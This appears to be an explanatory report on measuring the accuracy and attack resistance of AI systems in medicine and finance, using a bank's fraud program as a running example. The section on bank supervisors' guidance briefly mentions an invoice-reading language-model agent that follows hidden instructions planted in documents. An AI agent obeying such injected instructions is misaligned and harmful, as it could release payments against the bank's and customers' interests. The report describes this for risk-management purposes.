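In February 2026, the FDA added AAMI CR515, a consensus report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices, to its list of recognised standards, as Arnett reported in a trade magazine for hospital technicians. Recognition does not make the report compulsory, but manufacturers can use it as a reference and hospitals can ask vendors whether they followed it.

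### How much evidence stands behind authorised devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but few have evidence from trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every marketed AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde found the devices in the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue, then searched a trial register and a database of medical papers for studies of each one.

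| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| A trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A study of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small, uniform patient groups. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a system that lets manufacturers rely on a device's similarity to earlier devices.

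These figures count evidence and do not measure accuracy. A device without a registered trial may work well, and the search could have missed trials that used another product name or were never registered. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. A program that measures heart chamber size, for example, can be checked against an expert's measurement. An alarm for a deadly illness does need one, because its value depends on whether doctors act on it in time. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed that results with users can be much worse than the model's score when tested alone.

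A hospital should therefore treat authorisation as evidence that a device passed the tests its maker submitted, and still has to ask whether the test patients resembled its own. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that algorithms must be trained on data that reflect the intended patients and that makers should validate them in that population, MedTech Dive reported.

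### FDA policy on performance in use

The FDA has more often asked for evidence from real use than required it. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It warned that performance may "change or degrade over time" and advised manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring it, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In August 2025, it finalised separate, non-binding guidance on updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. Such a plan includes performance requirements and lets the manufacturer change an approved device without a new application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

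A month later, FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) said that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers already use in practice, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how users' habits affect a device over time. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, dates the request to 30 September, and the comment period ended on 1 December.

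The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the agency's form for reporting problems has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggested adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on. Without these fields, a program that gradually gets worse may never appear in the reports, because no single missed case looks like a malfunction.

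The request did not lead to a new rule in 2026. The January 2025 draft was still not final in October, although *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency has instead consulted on a newer kind of device and paid for a monitoring system.

On 18 August, FDA (2026) announced the consultation on devices built on generative AI, such as language models. On the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor a statement of what it will expect. Lenz (2026) summarises the discussion paper's main ideas in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

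The paper proposes grading a device's risk on two scales. The first measures how much the device does by itself, from offering information to acting without supervision, and the second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz compares this to the usual combination of probability and severity, since less supervision makes it more likely that an error will harm someone. Neither scale accounts for how often people use the device, so an advisory device with 10 million users could get the same grade as one used in three clinics.

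Before release, a manufacturer would run benchmarks and then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. It could use past patients' data, run the device silently alongside doctors or carry out a prospective study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Lenz finds the testing methods reasonable but notes that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria, which they have to do in advance, for a device whose answers vary. Lenz also doubts that the agency will accept more uncertainty early on in exchange for later monitoring, having seen it hesitate over similar offers. More than 500 comments arrived, with a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

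ECRI, a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical technology, is developing the monitoring system. ECRI (2026) announced the FDA contract on 3 December. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the plan in November without giving a value or a timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI will work with a group of US hospitals to measure how devices perform over time. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Useful results are therefore unlikely before 2028.

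ECRI also now accepts reports about AI tools through its older network for reporting device problems. In ECRI's survey, 9% of respondents said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This figure cannot be converted into an error rate because it is a share of respondents rather than decisions. Someone who used a tool 10,000 times and saw one error would count the same as someone who saw an error every day.

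### Payments and credit: testing on later periods

At a bank, the main harms are stolen money, unpaid loans and the refusal of honest customers. The main threat is that fraudsters change tactics once a bank learns to stop them. A random test set cannot measure how well the bank's program will detect new tactics, because the test set contains the same tactics, and often the same gangs, as the training data.

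Out-of-time testing means training a program on data from one period and testing it on data from a later one. For example, a bank might train a fraud program on payments from January to June, then test it on later payments.

| Test data | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Payments set aside at random from January to June | 95% |
| July | 91% |
| August | 88% |
| September | 79% |

The program misses 5% of frauds in the random test, but 21% by September. If the bank retrains it every three months, it should plan for a miss rate of about 21% at the end of each cycle. A sudden rise in missed frauds, like September's, suggests a new tactic more than a gradual change in customers' habits, so the bank should look at the missed frauds individually. One test of this kind covers only one set of new tactics, but repeating it with several cut-off dates shows how bad the worst months can be.

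The tester must also train the program only on what the bank knew at the time. Customers can take weeks to report a fraud, so at the end of June the bank would still have been treating some June frauds as legitimate payments. If the tester uses the records as they look in October, the training data will include reports the bank did not yet have, and the test will overstate the program's accuracy.

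Lenders have to wait much longer, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. The latest loans that a lender can use for testing are therefore already old. A lender also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To measure accuracy better, it could approve a small random sample of those just below its threshold and accept the extra losses.

### Loss-weighted detection

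For the payment screen, every missed fraud cost the same €200. Real frauds vary enormously in size, and a bank can weight them by the money involved:

loss-weighted detection rate = value of the frauds caught / value of all frauds

Suppose a payments company faces two kinds of fraud.

| | Frauds | Average value | Caught | Total value | Value caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 900 | €50 | 882 | €45,000 | €44,100 |
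| Bank transfers | 100 | €5,000 | 50 | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| All | 1,000 | €545 | 932 | €545,000 | €294,100 |

The program catches 93.2% of frauds by number but only 54.0% by value. A vendor paid according to the first figure would have little reason to get better at detecting bank transfer fraud, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining losses.

The weighted rate is much less stable, however. One more fraud of €200,000 would raise the rate to 66.3% if the program caught it and lower it to 39.5% if the program missed it. A company that judges its program by this figure from month to month may be reacting to a single payment. It should calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling its frauds, and report the results for very large payments separately.

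The amount stolen also does not fully measure the harm to the victim, since a €500 theft may be trivial to a company but ruinous to a pensioner. The weighted rate also leaves out false alarms, so it needs a second figure, such as the number of legitimate payments held for each fraud caught.

### Synthetic identities and cloned voices

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as one person's government identity number with a false name and date of birth. A criminal may use it to open an account, repay small loans on time for a year, then borrow as much as possible and disappear. No customer reports a theft, because the borrower never existed. The lender may record the loss as ordinary bad debt, and so not count it as a fraud missed by the program that approved the loan.

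An evaluator can look for invented borrowers in past losses. If a lender reviews 500 defaulted loans and cannot trace a real borrower for 60 of them, up to 12% of its apparent bad debts may be fraud. The lender can also submit invented applicants to an isolated copy of its system. It should report results separately for new identities and for those with a year of good repayments, because the latter cost criminals far more to prepare and are much harder to detect.

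Cloned voices need two measures because criminals use them in two ways. Some use a copy of a customer's voice to get past a telephone check. The bank can measure the success rate of this biometric attack for each cloning program, each length of recorded speech and a stated number of calls. The false match rate between random strangers is almost no use here, because a clone is designed to match the customer's voice.

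Other criminals use a cloned voice to deceive the customer. A parent who hears what sounds like their child asking for help may send the money themselves and pass every identity check, because the checks correctly confirm who the parent is. The bank therefore has to measure how many of these payments its fraud program stops, and how many customers cancel after a warning.

### Bank supervisors' model-risk guidance

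On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the supervisors' 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, which large US banks had followed for 15 years. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Two other federal bank supervisors issued the same text, including the OCC in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Many descriptions of bank rules still cite SR 11-7.

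The new guidance, SR 26-2, supports much of what a careful evaluator would do anyway. It describes these practices, among others:

- Testing a model on cases and periods outside its training data.
- Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened.
- "Effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed.
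- Monitoring whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change.
- Considering models together as well as one by one, because shared data or assumptions can make several fail at once.
- Checking models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

The guidance contains no pass marks. Each bank compares results with thresholds it sets itself, so two banks could follow the guidance equally well and accept very different error rates. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, which captures stolen money better than the trouble caused to an honest customer whose payment the bank refused.

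Supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies regard as too new and fast-changing.

Because of the last exclusion, the guidance covers only some of the systems in a modern fraud department. If the bank in the running example were a large US bank, the guidance would cover its fraud program, which is a conventional statistical model. It would not cover the language-model agent that reads invoices and releases payments, even though the agent is the one that follows hidden instructions. For such tools, the guidance says only that the bank's wider risk management should determine the controls.

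### The US Treasury's framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework does address newer kinds of AI. The US Treasury released it with a list of standard terms on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). Both documents are non-binding. *AI in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the Treasury's partnership with industry describes the framework as "industry-led", with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions and from US and foreign agencies. It adds that the two documents are part of a planned series of six.

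The framework adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to finance. NIST's version divides risk management into functions, categories and sub-categories. The new one adds 230 control objectives beneath them, each stating something an organisation should have in place, according to the accounting firm KPMG. An institution first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. A table then sorts the objectives by stage of adoption, so that a small bank with one chatbot does not have to address them all at once, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.

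The number 230 measures how much the framework covers, not how well any system works. A bank's documented process for testing its fraud program would count towards a control objective even if the tests showed that the program misses half of all telephone frauds. An evaluator can use the framework to find missing tests, but needs the test results to determine error rates.

ZwillGen expects the framework to influence audits, contracts and supervisors' examinations even where no regulator formally adopts it. Banks that use it should first check its references, because KPMG lists SR 11-7 among them, and supervisors withdrew that guidance two months after the framework came out.

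### What carries over between the sectors

Reporting each type of attack separately carries over best between sectors. It requires no special laboratory, only enough cases of each type, and it matters in every sector because attackers choose whichever method works. Reporting both kinds of error at a single setting also works in all three sectors, as does testing on something the developer has not seen, such as a new morphing program, another hospital's scanner or next month's frauds.

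Other parts of the biometric precedent depend on conditions that medicine and finance lack.

| | Identity checks | Medicine | Payments and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers learn the right answer | The laboratory knows who is at the camera | Later tests or expert judgement, which can be wrong | Customers' reports after weeks, or defaults after a year or more |
| Who tests independently | NIST and accredited laboratories | Researchers and some hospitals, with ECRI's system to come | Mostly the bank's own staff or consultants |
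| Who sets the pass mark | The buyer or a certification scheme | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | The bank |
| What most often makes a result out of date | New attack software | New equipment, patients or ways of working | New tactics |

Acceptable error rates do not transfer from one sector to another. An airport might accept a gate that turns away 0.3% of honest travellers, because an officer can check them in a minute. A bank that wrongly held 0.3% of 10 million daily payments would have 30,000 to check each day. In medicine, the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on whether the next step is a second look at the scan or an operation.

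A laboratory certificate is also less useful where much of the harm from an error depends on the system's surroundings. A test of whether a mask fools a camera should give similar results at any airport with the same lighting and equipment. But the harm from a missed tumour depends on when the patient is next examined, and the harm from a missed fraud depends on how quickly the bank can recall the money. Evaluators in medicine and finance can score attacks the way the laboratory does, but they have to collect many of their cases on site and keep collecting them.

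## Reporting the results and deciding on release

The bank now has a dozen measurements of its fraud program, from sensitivity in each payment channel to attackers' success rates. It has to decide from these whether, and where, to use the program.

### Adding scores up or requiring a minimum

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted total, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory, because a strong score can offset a weak one. Under a non-compensatory rule, poor performance on any critical measure limits the overall result, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains. The strictest version sets a minimum for each measure and fails any system that misses one.

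Suppose the bank scores two rival programs out of 100 on four measures with equal weights.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Catching ordinary frauds | 98 | 85 |
| Leaving honest payments alone | 95 | 80 |
| Speed | 95 | 80 |
| Catching fraudsters who adapt | 40 | 75 |
| Average | 82 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 77 | 80 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 75 |

Program A has the better average, although it is far worse against fraudsters who adapt. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that no choice of weights rules this out. With equal weights on four measures, a system that scores 100 on three and 0 on the critical one averages 75, and ranks above a system that scores 70 on all four. Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read words can outweigh one misplaced decimal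 point in the average.

Several methods fall between an average and a strict minimum. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a low score reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. This method ranks Program B above Program A, but Program A's score of 77 still looks respectable. The paper therefore adds rules that block release regardless of the score, including one for missing evidence. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) caps the weighted average at the lowest critical score, which would give Program A a score of 40.

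*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a hard minimum lets one badly calibrated measure determine the result. If Program A's score of 40 meant it caught 4 of 10 simulated frauds, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The remedy is to run more tests of the critical measure before anyone relies on it.

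A weighted total is right when the scores share a common unit and a gain on one is an acceptable exchange for a loss on another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls these conditions commensurability and compensability. The bank's expected cost meets both for its own money, because the €200 saved by catching a fraud covers 100 false alarms at €2 each. It does not meet the second for a pensioner who loses her savings, because the bank's lower staff costs don't compensate her. Setting minimum results suits harms like hers, and harms that are irreversible or illegal.

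Most evaluators will need both methods, in a fixed order. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) first screens out options with an unacceptable feature, such as clear discrimination, and then compares the rest on weighted criteria. Missing data never counts as a pass. Lonkar likewise would use a total score to rank systems that have qualified, but not to decide which ones qualify.

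*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo considers before each software release, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions and obedience to road rules. The company sets targets in advance but does not add the results into a single score, because it cannot yet express every kind of risk as a number. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although single events have blocked releases. A committee of senior leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

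This method lets experts act on several borderline results that no single limit would catch. But the paper leaves out the targets, so an outsider cannot tell how far a car could fall short of one and still be approved. Written minimums are safer for an organisation that has less experience than Waymo or whose managers badly want to launch.

### Setting the limits

Setting a limit requires a point of comparison. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how engineers justify limits under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. They may require a new system to match comparable systems already in use, to reduce risk overall, or to be as safe as is practicable. The bank could start from the losses its old program allows. It also needs one limit for all payments together and others for particular situations, such as telephone transfers. *Toward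 a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls these global and scenario-based limits.

The bank should set every limit before it sees the results, as with the minimum for each payment channel. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories likewise specify what risk they will accept before they determine whether the model's risks are acceptable and then decide whether to proceed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

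Lonkar compares each limit with the upper confidence bound on the error rate. For a limit of one error in 1,000 cases, the rule of three requires about 3,000 cases without an error. If the bank has five such limits and wants 95% confidence that all five hold, Lonkar's correction raises the number to about 4,600 for each. About 3,000 for each is enough if the bank only wants to avoid releasing a program that breaks a limit. Such a program has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and therefore of passing all five.

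A safety margin allows for what the test did not cover, since confidence bounds allow only for chance variation in the sample. Suppose the bank could tolerate 4,000 missed frauds a day for a few weeks, at a cost of €800,000 a day. It sets its limit at 2,000 a day because the program's miss rate doubled between the original test and the latest data and could double again before the next test.

Such a factor doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has measured. For those, it is better to limit the damage the system can do. Waymo caps the miles its fleet may drive on a new release, introduces the release in stages and allocates the mileage by city. The bank could similarly start by using its invoice-reading agent for a tenth of its payments, and require a person to approve any large payment before the agent sends it.

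### The payment screen under shift and attack

The bank now tests the program on 2,000 frauds from July to September 2026, and the program's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. Testers also pose as fraudsters and attempt 500 frauds, with up to ten tries at each, changing their approach after each refusal. The program stops 60% of these frauds.

If s is the share of fraudsters who adapt, the number of frauds missed each day is

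10,000 × [(1 − s) × 10% + s × 40%] = 1,000 + 3,000s

The bank thinks that about a tenth of fraudsters adapt today, but half might once word spreads. The ranges below combine the 95% interval for missed frauds with an average loss of €100 to €400 per missed fraud.

| Case | Missed frauds a day | Daily loss at €200 each | Range of daily loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 500 | €100,000 | €42,000 to €232,000 | 99.00% |
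| Recent data, nobody adapts | 1,000 | €200,000 | €85,000 to €460,000 | 98.99% |
| Recent data, a tenth adapt | 1,300 | €260,000 | €116,000 to €576,000 | 98.99% |
| Recent data, half adapt | 2,500 | €500,000 | €227,000 to €1.09 million | 98.98% |

Missed frauds rise fivefold from the first row to the last, while accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points. Each range is wide mostly because the average loss is uncertain. The bank could reduce that uncertainty by reviewing its records of past frauds.

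False alarms cost another €200,000 a day in every case. The bank compares the results with five limits that it set in advance.

| Limit | Result (95% interval or bound) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All errors cost under €1 million a day if a tenth adapt | €0.32 million to €0.78 million | Pass |
| False alarms on under 1.1% of honest payments | 0.94% to 1.06% | Pass |
| No more than one crash a day that lets a payment through unchecked | Up to 1 | Pass |
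| At least 75% of frauds caught in every channel | Telephone: 41% to 49% | Fail |
| No more than 2,000 missed frauds a day even if half adapt | 2,270 to 2,730 | Fail |

If the bank considered only expected cost, it would release the program. Even if half the fraudsters adapt, the program's errors cost about €0.70 million a day, compared with €2 million for no screening. A weakness of minimum results is that a bank that applied them blindly could reject a flawed program and end up with something worse. The bank should therefore write down a fallback for each limit in advance too. Reynolds accepts a narrower use after a failure only if the evaluator specified it beforehand, since anyone can find a group of cases that happened to pass.

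As a fallback, the bank would have staff check every telephone transfer and give the new program a tenth of the other payments, while the old program handled the rest. Losses from the new program would then be no more than about €50,000 a day at the central estimate, even if half the fraudsters adapted. To pass the last limit at full volume, the new program would have to stop about 75% of the frauds by fraudsters who adapt. Stopping 70% would lower the central estimate to 2,000, but the top of the interval would still be above the limit.

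A partial release can also depend on how sure the system is of each case. Let q be the chance that an output is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check and r the chance that an error remains after the check. Lonkar shows that a check is worth its cost when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a wrongly read invoice costs €200, a check costs €2, and 3% of checked invoices are still wrong. Staff should check every invoice that the agent has less than a 96% chance of reading correctly. If they don't have time to check that many, and no other cut-off meets the limits, the agent does not qualify to work alone.

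### Safety cases

A safety case explains why the tests bear on the release decision, which a table of passes and failures does not do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of a claim that is either true or false, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, but for systems with fixed designs and known failure modes.

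The claim should include a number and a time period. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. By the rule of three, showing this by observation alone would take 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or 7,500 years of use. The safety case has to break the claim into smaller, testable claims, and it lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undo a claim.

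For the fraud program, a short safety case could read as follows.

- **Claim:** from January to March 2027, the program would miss no more than 2,000 frauds a day on average at full volume, provided that no more than a quarter of fraudsters adapt.
- **Argument:** every fraudster either adapts or does not. The bank has measured the miss rate for each group, and weighting the two rates by the groups' shares gives about 1,750 missed frauds a day, or 1,900 at the top of the interval.
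- **Evidence:** the 2,000 recent frauds and the 500 simulated ones.
- **Defeaters:** more than a quarter of fraudsters adapt, real criminals are more skilled than the testers, or a new tactic works on ordinary frauds too.
- **Remaining risk:** if half adapt, the bank loses about €500,000 a day, and perhaps as much as €1.09 million.

This claim is weaker than the limit the program failed to meet, so it can't justify full release. But the bank's managers can use it to see what they would be relying on without being sure of it.

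*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes replacing or extending benchmark-only assurance with safety cases. These cases would include incident history and evidence about users, and would specify in advance which failures stop a launch or force a return to the previous version.

A well-organized safety case can still contain a bad argument. Reynolds points out that two well-supported findings do not always support a conclusion together, because the second may concern a different system, population or outcome from the first. For example, companies selling legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up real documents. This used evidence about the tools' design to support a claim about their results, and researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

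Lee and colleagues' worked example has a similar gap. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the model and 3.0% for two humans. In the case, Lee and colleagues claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so consistency is weak evidence of fairness or safety. The acceptance limit was also set at 5% inconsistency, so the human-model pair could have passed even if it had been clearly less consistent than the two humans.

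### A one-page accuracy statement

Few buyers will read a whole safety case, but a one-page statement can give them the figures that matter, as long as it includes the conditions under which each figure holds. Here is one for the fraud program.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Fraud program, version 4, holding payments with more than a 1% chance of fraud |
| Population and dates | The bank's card, app and telephone payments, July to September 2026; 2,000 frauds and 100,000 honest payments, with fraud reports received by 1 December |
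| Volume | 10 million payments a day, about 10,000 of them fraudulent |
| Errors by type and severity | 1,000 missed frauds a day (850 to 1,150), costing €200 each (€100 to €400); 99,900 false alarms (94,000 to 106,000), costing €2 each |
| Worst subgroup | Telephone transfers: 45% of frauds caught (41% to 49%), 220 missed a day |
| Upper bound for failures not seen | No crashes in 30 million test payments, so up to 1 a day with 95% confidence |
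| Results per threat vector | Fraudsters who adapt, ten attempts per fraud: 40% succeed (36% to 44%). Not tested: altered training data, stolen staff accounts |
| Remaining risk | If half of fraudsters adapt: 2,500 missed frauds and €500,000 a day |
| When the figures lapse | 31 March 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the model or threshold, the bank adds a payment channel, or fraud exceeds 2 in 1,000 payments |

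The entry for threat vectors lists the attacks nobody tried, because a reader might otherwise assume the system had withstood them. The last field is included because, as Reynolds points out, evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next, even if the product keeps its name. An organisation can either freeze the version it approved or retest after each update.

A retest should compare individual cases as well as totals. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved by a median of 6.8 points. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A vendor could truthfully report that an update left the fraud program's sensitivity at 90%, even if the program now missed a group of frauds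 it used to catch.

### BenchRisk: scoring the benchmarks

Vendors often have no results from the buyer's own cases and offer a public benchmark score instead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a tool for rating how far such a score can support a real decision. The paper reviews the documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its user and 196 measures that reduce the risk.

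Each failure has a severity from 0 to 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting the number of runs cuts its likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. The team adds up the points for each of five dimensions and rescales each total from 0 (no known risk removed) to 100 (all known risk removed).

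| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |

The benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, or how well a benchmark stays informative over time. Only AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private scored above 28. The others scored low mostly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had also taken no steps to avoid defining their task more broadly than they could cover. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean score, but its lowest score is 4, so a buyer who looked only at the mean would miss its main weakness.

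BenchRisk measures precautions, not how often a benchmark has misled anyone. The severities and likelihoods are expert guesses. When five of the researchers independently rated one benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some of them helped create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which ranked first. In future, benchmark authors will be able to report their own precautions without supplying evidence. The list of failures is probably more useful to a buyer than the scores, because the buyer can use it to question a vendor.

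### When a buyer needs one number

A procurement officer comparing 30 products will not study 30 statements, and if vendors do not offer a single number, somebody will make one up. This is a fair objection to everything above, but which number is least misleading depends on how the officer plans to use it.

| Purpose | Number | For the fraud program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between programs that meet the limits | Expected cost of errors at the buyer's own volume and base rate | €0.46 million a day if a tenth adapt |
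| Deciding on release | The lowest ratio of a limit to the upper bound on the measured failure; below 1 is a fail | 0.42 |
| Setting money aside for a bad month | Loss in a stated bad case | €500,000 a day from missed frauds |
| Comparing resistance to attack | Success rate of the worst attack type, with the attempts allowed | 40% within ten attempts |
| Telling staff how far to trust an alarm | Positive predictive value | 8% |

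The release ratio comes from telephone transfers, where the upper bound on the share of frauds missed is 59%. The bank allows the program to miss 25% of frauds in any channel, so the ratio is 25 / 59, or 0.42. Once staff take over those transfers, the lowest ratio is roughly 0.73 at full volume, and it comes from the limit on missed frauds if half of fraudsters adapt. The failed limit can't be identified from the ratio alone, so the bank should print the limit's name beside it.

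## Measuring errors after release

The bank's accuracy statement lapses on 31 March 2027, but fraudsters could make its figures wrong within weeks. In the bank's last test, the program missed about 1,000 frauds a day at full volume. To know whether that is still true, the bank has to keep looking for frauds among the payments the program let through.

### Random audits

In a random audit, staff pick some of a system's outputs at random, work out the right answer for each and count the errors. If they checked only the outputs that looked odd, they would find plenty of errors but could not tell how common errors are overall.

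The sample has to be large enough for a real change to stand out from chance. Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the auditor wants to notice. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, the number of labelled cases is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

It takes about 800 cases to notice that a 1% error rate has doubled. A sample that size would contain about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the original rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 80,000 cases. In general, detecting a doubling in a rare error takes about 8/p₀ cases, where p₀ is the original error rate. Smaller changes take more cases. For example, it takes about 2,800 to notice a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

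The fraud program is among the more expensive to check. About 1 in 10,000 of the payments it lets through is fraudulent, so the bank would need to check about 80,000 of them to notice if that rate doubled. At €2 a check, that would cost €160,000.

Uneven sampling requires fewer checks. If the 1% of unflagged payments with the highest fraud scores contain half of the missed frauds, about 1 in 200 of those payments is a fraud, and about 1,600 checks would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But a new tactic may work because it produces low scores, so the bank should also check some of the other payments and weight the two results by each group's share of all unflagged payments.

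### Late labels and complaints

Because customers report fraud late, the latest count of missed frauds is always too low. The bank can correct for this if it knows the usual delay. Suppose customers normally report 40% of missed frauds within a week. If they report 600 missed frauds from one Monday by the next, the program probably missed about 1,500 on the first Monday. This estimate will be too low if criminals switch to a fraud that victims discover slowly, such as a fake investment that appears to pay interest for a year.

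Other errors are discovered only when someone complains. If complaints halve, the system may have improved, or the bank may have made its complaints form harder to find. An audit helps to tell which happened. Suppose staff audit the agent that reads invoices and find 20 misread invoices, 5 of which customers had complained about. At that rate, 1,000 complaints would indicate about 4,000 errors, although with only 20 cases the true number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 11,500.

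### Refused loans and other hidden outcomes

Sometimes a system's decision prevents anyone from learning the right answer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and lending is the standard example. Suppose a program approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 320 of those approved (4%) default. Nobody knows how many of the 2,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted, so if the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3.2% to 23.2%.

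A program can even get worse while its measured results improve. Suppose an update makes it refuse another 1,000 of those applicants, 100 of whom would have defaulted. The default rate among approved borrowers falls from 4% to 3.1%, but the program now refuses 900 more people who would have repaid.

If the lender approves a random 200 of the original 2,000 refused applicants and 30 default, it can estimate that about 85% of the refused applicants would have repaid, give or take 5 percentage points. The lender loses money on the 30 defaults. It would lose less by approving only applicants just below the threshold, but it would learn nothing about those far below it.

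Alarms that work create a similar gap. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat an infection early and sepsis never develops, the alarm will look false in the hospital's records. Withholding some alarms at random would show how often they are right, but patients could die, so hospitals usually have to rely on experts reading the patients' notes.

### Drift alarms and their false alarms

A drift alarm is software that compares a system's recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period and alerts staff when the two differ. It needs no labels, so it can react the same day. The bank might track the average payment, the share of payments going to new accounts and the share the program flags.

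Drift is only indirect evidence of errors. Payments change every Christmas, but the program doesn't necessarily become less accurate. Errors can also rise without visible drift if a new kind of fraud looks just like honest payments.

If the bank tests 50 such measures every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 180 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Staff will soon stop reading them. Cutting that to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 18,000 for each test, which would make real changes harder to notice.

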